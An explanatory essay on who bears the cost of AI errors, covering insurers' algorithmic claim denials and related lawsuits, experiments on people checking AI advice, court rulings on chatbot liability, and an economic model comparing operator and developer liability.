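
A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong given the information the insurer had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the patient's doctor supplied later. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from such paperwork problems.

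UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. That could mean that its first reviews were very poor, that missing documents nearly always turned up, or that it paid almost anyone who objected. The average across all 19 insurers was 95%, and UnitedHealth handled 42% of the appeals, so the others must have overturned about 92% of theirs. By contrast, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. Something is therefore going wrong with first decisions about skilled nursing in particular, and naviHealth, which processed half of those requests, is one possible source. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors.

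The penalty that insurers should face also depends on the share of denials that were wrong. If half of the skilled nursing denials were wrong, appeals reversed 17 of every 50 wrongful denials, and an extra penalty of 1.9 times the claim would be enough. If only 17% were wrong, appeals corrected every error, and insurers gained only from the delay. The multiples in the table are therefore close to upper limits. Under the complaint's figures, the multiple would fall from 555 to about 55 if one denial in ten was wrong.

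If the penalty were too high, insurers would approve doubtful requests to be safe. An insurer might do this if it had to pay five times the claim whenever a missing document turned up. AHIP argues that the cost and quality of this kind of care vary widely, and paying for care that patients don't need raises costs for everyone. The inspector general's staff acknowledged that they could not tell from their data which denials were improper. Finding out would require doctors independent of the insurers to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

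### Where the lawsuits stand

A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, could make an insurer pay for denials that nobody appealed. That would give the insurer a much stronger reason to check claims before denying them than a higher appeal rate would.

In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed because UnitedHealthcare's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made those decisions instead.

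The court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients. In March 2026 a magistrate judge went further and ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how much the company expected to save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and its internal AI Review Board's assessment of the tool. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. UnitedHealth had objected that some of the requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, a dispute the magistrate judge left for later.

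The personnel records may matter more than nH Predict's code because they could show whether coordinators were penalized for disagreeing with it. That is the main question if a human formally made every decision.

The plaintiffs want damages for overpaid premiums, among other things. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid for reviews by doctors and did not get them. If a million members had each overpaid by $5 a month, the damages would be $60 million a year, even if few of them had appealed. UnitedHealth is invoking the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the magistrate judge allowed the company to add this defence on 1 September 2026 and gave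 the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. If the defence succeeds, the plaintiffs can still seek compensation for breaches of the contract, but they may have to show what each patient lost.

The case against Cigna has moved more slowly. Six patients were suing when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge ruled that three of them could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna produced a sworn statement that the system had not processed their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, Courthouse News reports.

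The other three patients could continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and violated California's unfair competition law. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret those terms, as the insurance broker NFP explains, but the judge said that letting an algorithm decide while a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the plan. He was ruling on whether the alleged conduct would break the law, and has not found that it happened.

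By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and both sides asked for more time in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The existing schedule gave them until February 2027, more than three and a half years after the case began, to finish arguing whether it could proceed as a class action.

Cigna denied a claim from one of the two, Randall Rentsch, in February 2018. His denial letter mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned how Cigna used it only from ProPublica's report five years later. Cigna argued that he had sued too late. Missing reviews are hard to discover because patients can see that an insurer has refused to pay, but not how long the doctor spent on the decision.

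### What the law requires of the doctor

Before California had a law on AI, it already allowed only a licensed physician, or another professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The Cigna plaintiffs rely on that provision. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added rules for AI, algorithms and other software. An insurer's tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just group data, and must not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

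Other states have passed similar laws. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each one individually. But these laws do not cover everyone, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage and states generally cannot regulate health plans in which an employer pays the claims itself.

Since 2024, according to KFF, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and have let them use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or check that care is medically necessary. A physician or other suitable health professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in 2024 that they could use software to predict the length of a patient's stay but could not end coverage based on the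 prediction alone.

A doctor's signature adds almost nothing to the cost of a denial if the doctor doesn't open the file. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, 1.2 seconds of it costs about 7 cents. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's denial letter had signed about 60,000 denials in one month. A doctor who never opens the file also cannot catch errors that only the file would reveal.

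Not all regulators accept that a signature is enough. Maryland's insurance authority told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system thought it might fall into a legal grey area, but said the company's lawyers had approved it. Cigna then used it for more than a decade before the question reached a judge.

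California's regulator can fine an insurer for each failure to follow the review rules, and Medicare can fine an insurer or stop it from enrolling new members. But neither ProPublica's report nor the senators' letter mentions a fine against Cigna or UnitedHealth for denying claims without a proper review.

A regulator could prove a missing review much more easily than a wrongful denial. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx claims each had handled, so it already had the evidence in a spreadsheet. If the regulator could inspect such records for every denial, it would discover nearly every missing review, and a fine slightly above the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test would make unreviewed denials of that test unprofitable. A $135 fine on each of 300,000 denials would total about $40 million.

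Insurers might respond by having doctors leave each file open for a few minutes without reading it. If every denial got a $200 review, insurers would go back to paying for small tests that patients didn't need. Outside doctors could instead review a random one in 20 denials, at an average cost of $10 per denial. For each wrongful denial they found, the insurer would pay the claim plus 19 times its value, or $2,700 in all for a $135 test. If those doctors caught every error in their sample, the insurer would gain nothing on average from a wrongful denial, even if no patient appealed.

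## Employees who are told to check and do not

When a court fines a lawyer for an invented citation, the penalty falls on the person who should have checked it. Most firms, however, assign checking to an employee, so a penalty on the firm improves checking only if it changes what that employee does. Some employers instead discourage employees from departing from the software's output. Staff at naviHealth, for example, reportedly risked discipline if patients' stays strayed from its software's predictions.

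Suppose a court sets the sanction in the first section's example at the ideal $40,000. The $15 check saves the firm $36 in expected penalties, so the firm tells an employee to check every output. But the employee loses only a $1,000 bonus if an error comes to light, so each check saves the employee an expected 90 cents (2% × 90% × 5% × $1,000). The firm pays for the employee's time either way, but the check is tedious and puts the employee behind on other work. If avoiding that is worth $3 to the employee, the employee skips the check and approves the output. Doubling the firm's fine to $80,000 doesn't change this, because the employee still loses only the bonus.

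### Doing the task, delegating it or checking the AI

A worker with an AI system has three options: do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI and use the result unchecked, or delegate it and check the result, redoing the task if the check finds an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who picks the option that is best for them, taking effort into account. The firm also wants the task to succeed, but it has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of the effort.

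In the numerical example, the worker gains 8 points if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, while the firm gains 14 or loses 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The firm subtracts 30% of the worker's effort from its own payoff. The table applies these numbers to a worker who would spend 2 points of effort doing the task by hand.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the firm |
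|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (skilled checker) | 76% | 3.6 | 7.5 |

Doing the task by hand instead of delegating it unchecked raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. The difference between success and failure is 26 points for the firm and 14 for the worker, so the higher chance is worth 2.6 points to the firm but only 1.4 to the worker. Doing the task by hand takes 2 points of effort, so the worker delegates it unchecked.

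Whether the worker also checks depends on skill. In the example, a worker who puts effort s into checking finds a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, where α measures the worker's skill at checking. The skilled checker in the table has an α of 0.5, finds 42% of the errors and leaves the firm better off than before it had AI. A worker with an α of 0.15 would gain less than a point from each point of checking effort and so never checks, and the firm's value drops from 6.9 to 4.9.

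If a regulator fined the firm 20 points for each failure, the firm would lose another 7 points on average when the worker delegated without checking, but the worker would lose nothing. The fine helps only if the firm responds by giving the worker more to gain or lose. The worker who is poor at checking would start to check a little with about 15.4 points at stake instead of 14, and would go back to doing the task by hand with 22.

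Better AI can leave the firm worse off. For example, suppose a fast worker needs only 1 point of effort to do the task but cannot spot any AI errors. This worker does the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker delegates, so the success rate falls from 75% to 70% and the firm's value falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

Training can also lower the success rate, for a similar reason. When the fast worker's α rises past about 0.35, checking the AI becomes slightly less trouble than doing the task, and the worker switches all at once from doing the task to checking. At that point the worker still misses about two-thirds of the AI's errors, so the success rate drops to about 74%. Further training would raise it above its level before the switch.

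Huang and colleagues also consider paying workers to check, at 0.2 points for each point of effort. This lowers by a fifth the skill at which checking becomes worthwhile. The poor checker in the example starts to check and finds about 5% of the AI's errors, which raises the firm's value, net of the reward, from 4.9 to about 5.2. That is still well below the 6.9 it had when the worker did the task by hand. The skilled checker finds 48% of the errors instead of 42%. But some fast workers would also stop doing the task by hand to earn the reward. One with an α of 0.32 would succeed about as often as before, and the firm would have to pay the reward as well.

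These numbers are invented, and the paper uses real data only to show how a firm could estimate them. The data come from a clinician who read 38 patient cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every diagnosis in 17 cases. With an AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and spent about a third less time on each case. The AI alone matched the experts in 14. The two-case difference between working alone and working with the AI could easily be chance, but the paper's model predicts this pattern for a worker who saves effort and doesn't check very well.

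### Recruiters with good and bad AI

An early experiment on this problem used prediction software, not chatbots. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

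Some recruiters worked without software, while others had software that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and were told in their instructions roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters without software spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% software spent about 30 seconds and followed its advice 53% of the time, while those with the 85% software spent about 19 seconds and followed it 74% of the time.

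In Dell'Acqua's model, people make an effort only when the software leaves them in enough doubt to justify it, so less effort made sense for the recruiters with better software. The weaker software made recruiters slow down, while the 85% software hardly reduced the time they spent compared with having none. This differs a little from the title's image of someone dozing off.

The study's finding that worse AI leads to better decisions is much weaker, though it is often cited. Recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the weaker software and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider on a scale that also accounted for their confidence, but was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

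Collins also points out that the better software would have scored 85% if the recruiters had always followed its advice. Their checking made the decisions worse because they rejected more good advice than bad. Even recruiters who were told their software was right more than 99% of the time overruled it in about 15% of cases. The rule in the first section assumed that a check never rejects a correct output. Where that is false, a firm that penalises staff for every missed error may find that they overrule the software more often and make fewer correct decisions.

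### Paying people to catch the AI's mistakes

More recent experiments vary what people earn for being right. Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes this as a test of whether people override their first intuition. Participants could consult a chatbot, but they did not know it was set to give confident wrong answers to some of the problems.

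In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they still accepted its answer most of the time, but they rejected it in 42.3% of cases, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good answers from bad, not just more suspicious.

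An earlier experiment in the series made checking harder by limiting some participants to 30 seconds per problem. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the problems it got wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. A manager who asks staff to check every output without lowering their quotas puts them under similar time pressure.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested a penalty for errors. Participants could answer or decline to answer questions about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could ask for advice from an AI that was nearly always wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the experiment that reminded them of this before every question, they asked for AI advice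 on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and got 16% right, up from 11%. People without access to the AI got 27% or 28% right.

Both of these experiments paid for correct answers. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, instead paid people for working without the AI. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the effort divided by what is at stake. If a correct answer pays 6 pence and the effort of finding it feels like losing 1 penny, people would use the AI even when they are up to 17 percentage points more accurate than it is.

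To change that, Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. A third of them earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. Another third earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the image themselves. The rest earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

| Experiment | What changed | Reliance on the AI | Correct answers |
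|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Pay for accuracy, with feedback | Accepted 58% of wrong advice, down from 80% | 46% when the AI was wrong, up from 31% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents gained or lost per answer, with reminders | Sought advice on 4.5 of 6 questions, down from 5.3 | 16%, up from 11% |
| Holstein and colleagues | Bonus for solving any image alone | Accepted 13% of AI answers, down from 51% | 63.2%, down from 64.3% |
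| Holstein and colleagues | Bonus only where the AI was unsure | Accepted 20% of AI answers, down from 51% | 65.3%, up from 64.3% |

The bonus for solving any image alone reduced reliance on the AI the most but did not improve accuracy, partly because many people gamed it. They clicked the button to solve the image themselves, then submitted the AI's answer, which they had already seen. In that group, 45% of answers fitted this pattern, against 17% among people who had no bonus to collect, though some of these matches must be honest agreement. A firm that rewards its staff for appearing to check could expect the same.

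The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on images that people usually classify better than the AI. But this group worked more slowly and finished about 24 images instead of 25. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, against 16.3 without any bonus. Whether the bonus is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs the firm compared with a delay.

Paying people for accuracy does not always help either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for human raters did not raise their overall accuracy or reduce their reliance on wrong AI advice, although it seemed to help on harder examples.

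None of these experiments tested what happens when people must answer to a boss or a client for their mistakes. Workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses, interviewed for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), said they checked AI output mainly when an outsider might challenge it. One sales and marketing lead looked up sources even for output that seemed correct, to be able to defend it. These interviews fit the idea that accountability prompts checking, but they can't measure how much checking it adds or how many errors the checks catch.

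People's own reports are a poor guide to how much they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time, but someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say that. An employer who asks staff the same question will learn little about the errors they let through.

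### Code that nobody has read

Software developers face the same choice between doing the work, delegating it and checking it. AI has made delegation far more attractive. Murray reports that the accuracy of AI coding tools on SWE-bench, a standard test, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year, and the tools have improved since. Murray gives no figure for how much code ships unreviewed.

Suppose an AI system writes a 2,000-line change and an employee can carefully review 400 lines an hour. The review takes five hours, during which the employee falls behind on other work. Approving the change unread takes a few seconds. If the change contains a fault, months may pass before anyone notices, and by then several people may have edited the same code. The firm bears the cost of the failure, and the reviewer may not remember the change.

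Software firms can detect skipped checks more easily than most employers, because their systems usually record who approved each change and when. A count of approved changes would overstate how much code people review, just as Cigna's signed denials overstated how much its doctors reviewed. A firm could instead compare the length of each change with the time the reviewer had it open, to find approvals too fast for the reviewer to have read the code, such as 2,000 lines in two minutes. It could then trace later faults to the changes that caused them and see whether quickly approved code fails more often than carefully read code of similar difficulty.

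That comparison might show that some reviews aren't worth doing. Five hours at $100 an hour cost $500, which is too much for a script that one person will run once but may be well worth it for code that handles payments. The firm could also limit AI-written changes to 200 lines, so that each review takes half an hour and a reviewer has less reason to skip it. Automated tests are even cheaper and don't require anyone to be patient, but they find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

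### Is it incentives or inattention?

Perhaps employees would fail to notice AI errors however much they stood to lose. The film experiments give this objection some support. With money at stake and AI advice on request, participants lost an average of about six cents per question, though they could have avoided any loss by declining to answer. Many apparently believed the AI. Laziness doesn't explain their losses, since saying "I don't know" takes no effort. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised the average from 38 to 74, even when wrong answers cost money.

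Someone who wrongly believes that an AI system makes almost no errors will see no point in checking its output. Huang and colleagues find that workers in their model delegate too much when they overestimate the AI, even if their incentives are otherwise unchanged. A larger penalty does little here, because the worker multiplies it by an estimated error rate that is far too low.

But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because people were more attentive when they had more reason to be. In the image experiment, members of the group with the targeted bonus accepted 45% of the AI's answers when no bonus was available and only 10% when one was. The recruiters also took longer over each application when they knew their software made more mistakes. The stakes were also only 10 or 20 cents, so these experiments are weak evidence of how carefully people would check if they could lose their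 job over an error.

Shaw and Nave's result fits both explanations, because they changed pay and feedback together. The pay gave people a reason to be careful, and the feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. Separating their effects would require two more groups, one with pay alone and one with feedback alone.

Who should pay depends on why employees fail to check. If weak incentives are the problem, the firm has to pass part of the penalty on to its staff, through bonuses, promotions or dismissal. It can pass on only so much, because few employees could pay a $40,000 sanction and the most that many can lose is their job. If inattention is the problem, punishing employees mostly makes them miserable, but fining the firm can still improve checking because the firm decides how many outputs each person reviews, what feedback they get and whether software does part of the checking.

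Planting known errors among the outputs addresses both problems. Staff learn that the AI can be wrong, and the firm learns who is checking. In the opening example, outsiders discover so few errors that the employee's potential loss from a real one would have to rise from $1,000 to about $3,333 before the $3 check became worthwhile. But the firm knows about every error it plants. If it planted an error in one of every 50 outputs and paid $120 for each one found, the check would be worth about $3.06 to the employee. The rewards would cost the firm about $2.16 per output, much less than the $21 it gains from the check. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or staff would learn to look only for the fakes.

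## Making the user or the developer of an AI system pay for its errors

A firm that has to pay for an AI error can try to pass the cost to the employee who missed it or to the developer who built the system. The developer can also prevent errors by making the system more accurate. But the victim collects damages only once, so the more the developer has to pay, the less the firm pays and the less reason it has to check the system's output.

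In the best-known rulings on chatbots, the operator has paid.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the discount within a week, and spent the next three months trying to get it.

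In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He also did not accept that Moffatt should have found the right answer on the page the chatbot linked to, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

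The airline had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 for the discount the chatbot had promised, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The error therefore cost the airline only about C$161 more than honouring the promise would have.

Suppose the chatbot misled 100 customers the same way and five of them went to the tribunal. The airline would pay those five about C$4,060 and keep about C$61,800 in discounts promised to the other 95. As with health insurers' denials, the operator can profit from the error. Yet preventing it would have been cheap, because an employee could have compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's own policies and fixed the problem for every later customer.

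Bad publicity probably cost Air Canada more than the award did. The story spread widely, and Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer quoted in National Magazine, asked whether the airline would have been better off settling. He added that it may have tried, and it had in fact offered a C$200 coupon. A firm that quietly settles with the few customers who persist avoids both the publicity and the ruling, so it has little reason to test its chatbot.

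### German rulings in 2026

In April 2025 a German clinic's chatbot told a visitor that the clinic's managing directors, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but have no specialist qualification. The clinic had a better excuse than Air Canada, because it said that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, using only the clinic's own texts, which did not contain the error.

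The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic in May 2026. Its judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, describes the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic sufficiently controlled. The court based this finding on how easily the clinic got the chatbot fixed after the complaint, with a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. If the repair was that easy, testing the chatbot beforehand would probably have been cheap too.

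The clinic has to pay €260 for the association's warning letter, plus the costs of the case, and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation that is its fault. It therefore has a strong reason to prevent another error, but other clinics have little reason to look for errors of their own. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a firm's website. The German decision may be overturned because, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

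Google lost a case in Munich the same month over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Two of them had falsely linked a publishing house to subscription scams. For ordinary search results, Google is liable only if it fails to act after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The regional court held Google directly liable for the summaries because they are its own statements (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026) considers this theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

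Google argued that readers could follow the links and check the summary themselves. The court answered that a false statement does not become lawful just because further research would disprove it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The court added that Google could compare a summary with its sources but had not done so even after the publisher complained. The ruling is an interim injunction, so it is provisional.

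A Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for the chatbot's false public statement that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

Google and the company behind Grok run systems they developed themselves, and nobody sued Curia Consulting in the Hamm case. So none of these courts had to decide whether an operator or an outside developer was liable.

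### A model with an operator and a developer

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the choice of whether to check AI output. The operator in the model is an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who must choose between a safe act and a risky one. An architect, for example, can use a proven design or an innovative one that earns more but may fail and harm someone else.

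First the developer decides how much to spend on accuracy and sets a price for its AI system. The operator sees the price but not the spending. If the operator buys the system, the system recommends for or against the risky act. The operator can then pay to check the recommendation before deciding whether to act.

Here H is the harm to a third party when the risky act goes wrong, whereas in the first section it was the harm from any AI error. The symbol q is the chance of a bad state, in which the risky act would do harm whatever the AI recommends. The example values are made up, and money is in thousands of dollars.

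| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Operator's gain from the risky act | 1 |
| H | Harm to a third party if the state is bad | 4 |
| q | Chance that the state is bad | 40% |
| ρ | Accuracy: chance that the AI's recommendation rests on sound information | Varies |
| k | Cost of a check | 0.1 |
| m | Catch rate: chance that a check exposes an unsound recommendation | 80% |
| d | Operator's loss of reputation if harm occurs | 0 |

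A sound recommendation is always correct. An unsound one, which De Chiara and colleagues call a hallucination, is random and so is right half the time. If half of a system's recommendations are sound (an accuracy of 0.5), it therefore gives the right recommendation in 75% of cases. A check never casts doubt on a sound recommendation. If it exposes a hallucination, the operator knows only that 40% of innovative designs fail. The expected harm from the innovative design is then $1,600, more than the $1,000 gain, so a liable operator uses the proven design.

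### When the operator is liable

Suppose an architect uses an AI system with an accuracy of 0.5 on 1,000 projects. It recommends the innovative design for 550 of them, and 100 of those designs would fail. If the architect follows every recommendation without checking it, the 550 projects bring in $550,000 and the failures cost $400,000 in damages, which leaves $150,000.

Checking the 550 recommendations costs $55,000 and exposes 200 of the 250 hallucinations among them. The architect drops those 200 designs, of which 80 would have failed and 120 would have worked. The remaining 350 bring in $350,000, but 20 of them fail, leaving the architect with $215,000 after paying for the checks and the damages. Checking leaves the architect $65,000 better off, even though it discards more good designs than bad ones.

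With no reputational loss, the architect starts using the AI, and checks its favourable recommendations, once its accuracy reaches

((1 − m)(qH − V) + k) / ((1 − m)(qH − V) + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)) = 0.22/1.30 ≈ 0.17

and stops checking when accuracy exceeds

(m(qH − V) − k) / (m(qH − V) − k + 2(1 − q)k) = 0.38/0.50 = 0.76

Below 0.17, even a checked recommendation is too unreliable to act on, so the architect sticks to the proven design. Above 0.76, where the AI is right at least 88% of the time, hallucinations are too rare to justify checking. These choices are also the best for society, because a liable architect pays for all the harm as well as the checks.

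The developer, however, spends nothing on accuracy. It cannot charge more for a better system because buyers cannot see what it spends, and somebody else pays for the errors. Buyers expect this, so they assume the system has only the accuracy that publicly known technology provides, which De Chiara and colleagues call its baseline accuracy.

### When the developer is liable

If the developer pays for harm that follows from its system's recommendations, the architect never checks. The architect earns $1,000 by following a favourable recommendation, whether or not the design fails. A check would cost $100 and could only give the architect a reason to give up the $1,000. With an accuracy of 0.5, the 1,000 projects would then yield $150,000 after damages instead of $215,000.

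If the system's accuracy were only 0.1, an architect who followed it unchecked would cause an average net loss to society of $210 per project. But the developer would have to cover the damages, and below an accuracy of one-third, they exceed the most it could charge for the system. The developer therefore would not sell it, which limits the damage a careless operator can do.

Liability also gives the developer a reason to invest in accuracy. A hallucination does harm only if the state is bad (probability q) and the coin toss selects the risky act (probability one-half). Raising accuracy by a small amount therefore reduces expected damages by qH/2 times that amount. In the example, qH/2 is 0.8, so an increase of 0.01 saves the developer $8 per project.

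If the operator checks, it misses a share 1 − m of hallucinations, and the developer's benefit falls to (1 − m)qH/2. An increase of 0.01 is then worth $1.60 per project, or 40 cents if checks catch 95% of hallucinations. An operator that gets better at checking can therefore end up with a less accurate AI system.

Even when nobody checks, a liable developer invests slightly too little. It counts only the $8 in damages that each increase of 0.01 saves it, but society gains $9 because the architect also misses fewer good designs.

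### Why better AI can change who should pay

A liable operator checks the output, while a liable developer makes the system more accurate. To compare the two, suppose that raising accuracy by x costs 4x² thousand dollars per project, so that the first increase of 0.1 costs $40 and the next costs $120. A liable developer raises accuracy by 0.1, because beyond that each further 0.01 costs more than the $8 it saves. The table shows the average gain per project to everyone involved, after subtracting harm and the costs of checking and investment.

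| Baseline accuracy | Operator liable | Value | Developer liable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Safe design only | $0 | AI not for sale | $0 |
| 0.3 | Checks | $85 | No checks, accuracy 0.4 | $20 |
| 0.5 | Checks | $215 | No checks, accuracy 0.6 | $200 |
| 0.7 | Checks | $345 | No checks, accuracy 0.8 | $380 |
| 0.8 | No checks | $420 | No checks, accuracy 0.9 | $470 |

The best rule switches from operator to developer liability at a baseline accuracy of 0.56. A more accurate AI hallucinates less, so losing the checks does less harm, while the developer's investment is still worthwhile. The switch comes well below 0.76, the accuracy at which an architect who is held liable would stop checking.

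The switching point depends on the cost of accuracy, which is invented here, but De Chiara and colleagues prove two general results for risky acts like this one. Operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads the operator to check. Developer liability becomes better once accuracy passes a certain level, which is always lower than the level at which a liable operator stops checking. A legislature that made operators liable for the errors of early chatbots could therefore have been right at the time and still need to change the rule as chatbots become more accurate.

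### Operators with a reputation to lose

Some operators will check even when they are protected from liability, because errors can also damage their reputation. An architect whose building fails may lose clients, and the developer cannot win them back. In the model, this risk is enough to make the operator check once the loss of reputation, d, exceeds V/q, which is $2,500 in the example.

Suppose it is $3,000. An architect who does not have to pay damages now checks recommendations when the AI's accuracy is between 0.11 and 0.33. An architect who is also liable for the harm would check between 0.30 and 0.92. From 0.11 to 0.30, developer liability produces more checking than operator liability. Society would be better off with the proven design in that range, and the liable architect would have used it, so the extra checking is not an improvement. Above 0.33, the architect who is protected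 from damages checks too little, as before.

Better AI can then make everyone worse off. At an accuracy of 0.32, the protected architect checks the system's output, and the system is worth selling. At 0.40, the architect no longer checks, and the damages would exceed what the developer could charge. Unless the developer invests in further improvements, the system is not sold again until its accuracy reaches 0.60.

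De Chiara and colleagues also argue that protection can make such an operator too cautious, so that it chooses the safe act when a liable operator would check and go ahead, but their own formulas rule this out. At a given price for the AI, protection makes no course of action less attractive to the operator, so if checking and going ahead is worthwhile for a liable operator, it is also worthwhile for a protected one.

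### Escaping liability by checking

A third rule is meant to encourage both checking by the operator and investment by the developer. The operator is liable if it did not check the output, and otherwise the developer is liable. This is like negligence, except that the developer pays the victims when the operator was careful, so it has some reason to improve the system.

The outcome depends on what the operator can prove. Suppose it can prove what the check found, and escapes liability only if the check found nothing wrong. With no reputation at stake, the architect then checks whenever the AI's accuracy is below 0.85, compared with 0.76 under operator liability. Checks between those two levels cost society more than they are worth, because their main benefit to the architect is protection from damages. The waste is small, about $10 per project at an accuracy of 0.80.

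At a baseline accuracy of 0.5, this rule beats both of the others. The developer still pays for hallucinations that the check misses, so it raises accuracy by 0.02, and the average project is worth $226. Above a baseline of about 0.61, developer liability is better. Under this rule, once accuracy is so high that the operator no longer checks, the developer owes nothing and has no reason to invest in accuracy.

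If the operator can prove only that it checked, the rule works much worse. The architect pays $100 for the check, ignores the result and uses the innovative design anyway, because the developer is liable for any failure. This is worthwhile for the architect until accuracy reaches 0.93, and the money spent on checks is wasted. In practice, proof of a check may be worth even less. If a signature were enough, a firm could protect itself for a few cents, which is roughly what it cost Cigna to have a doctor sign a denial without opening the file.

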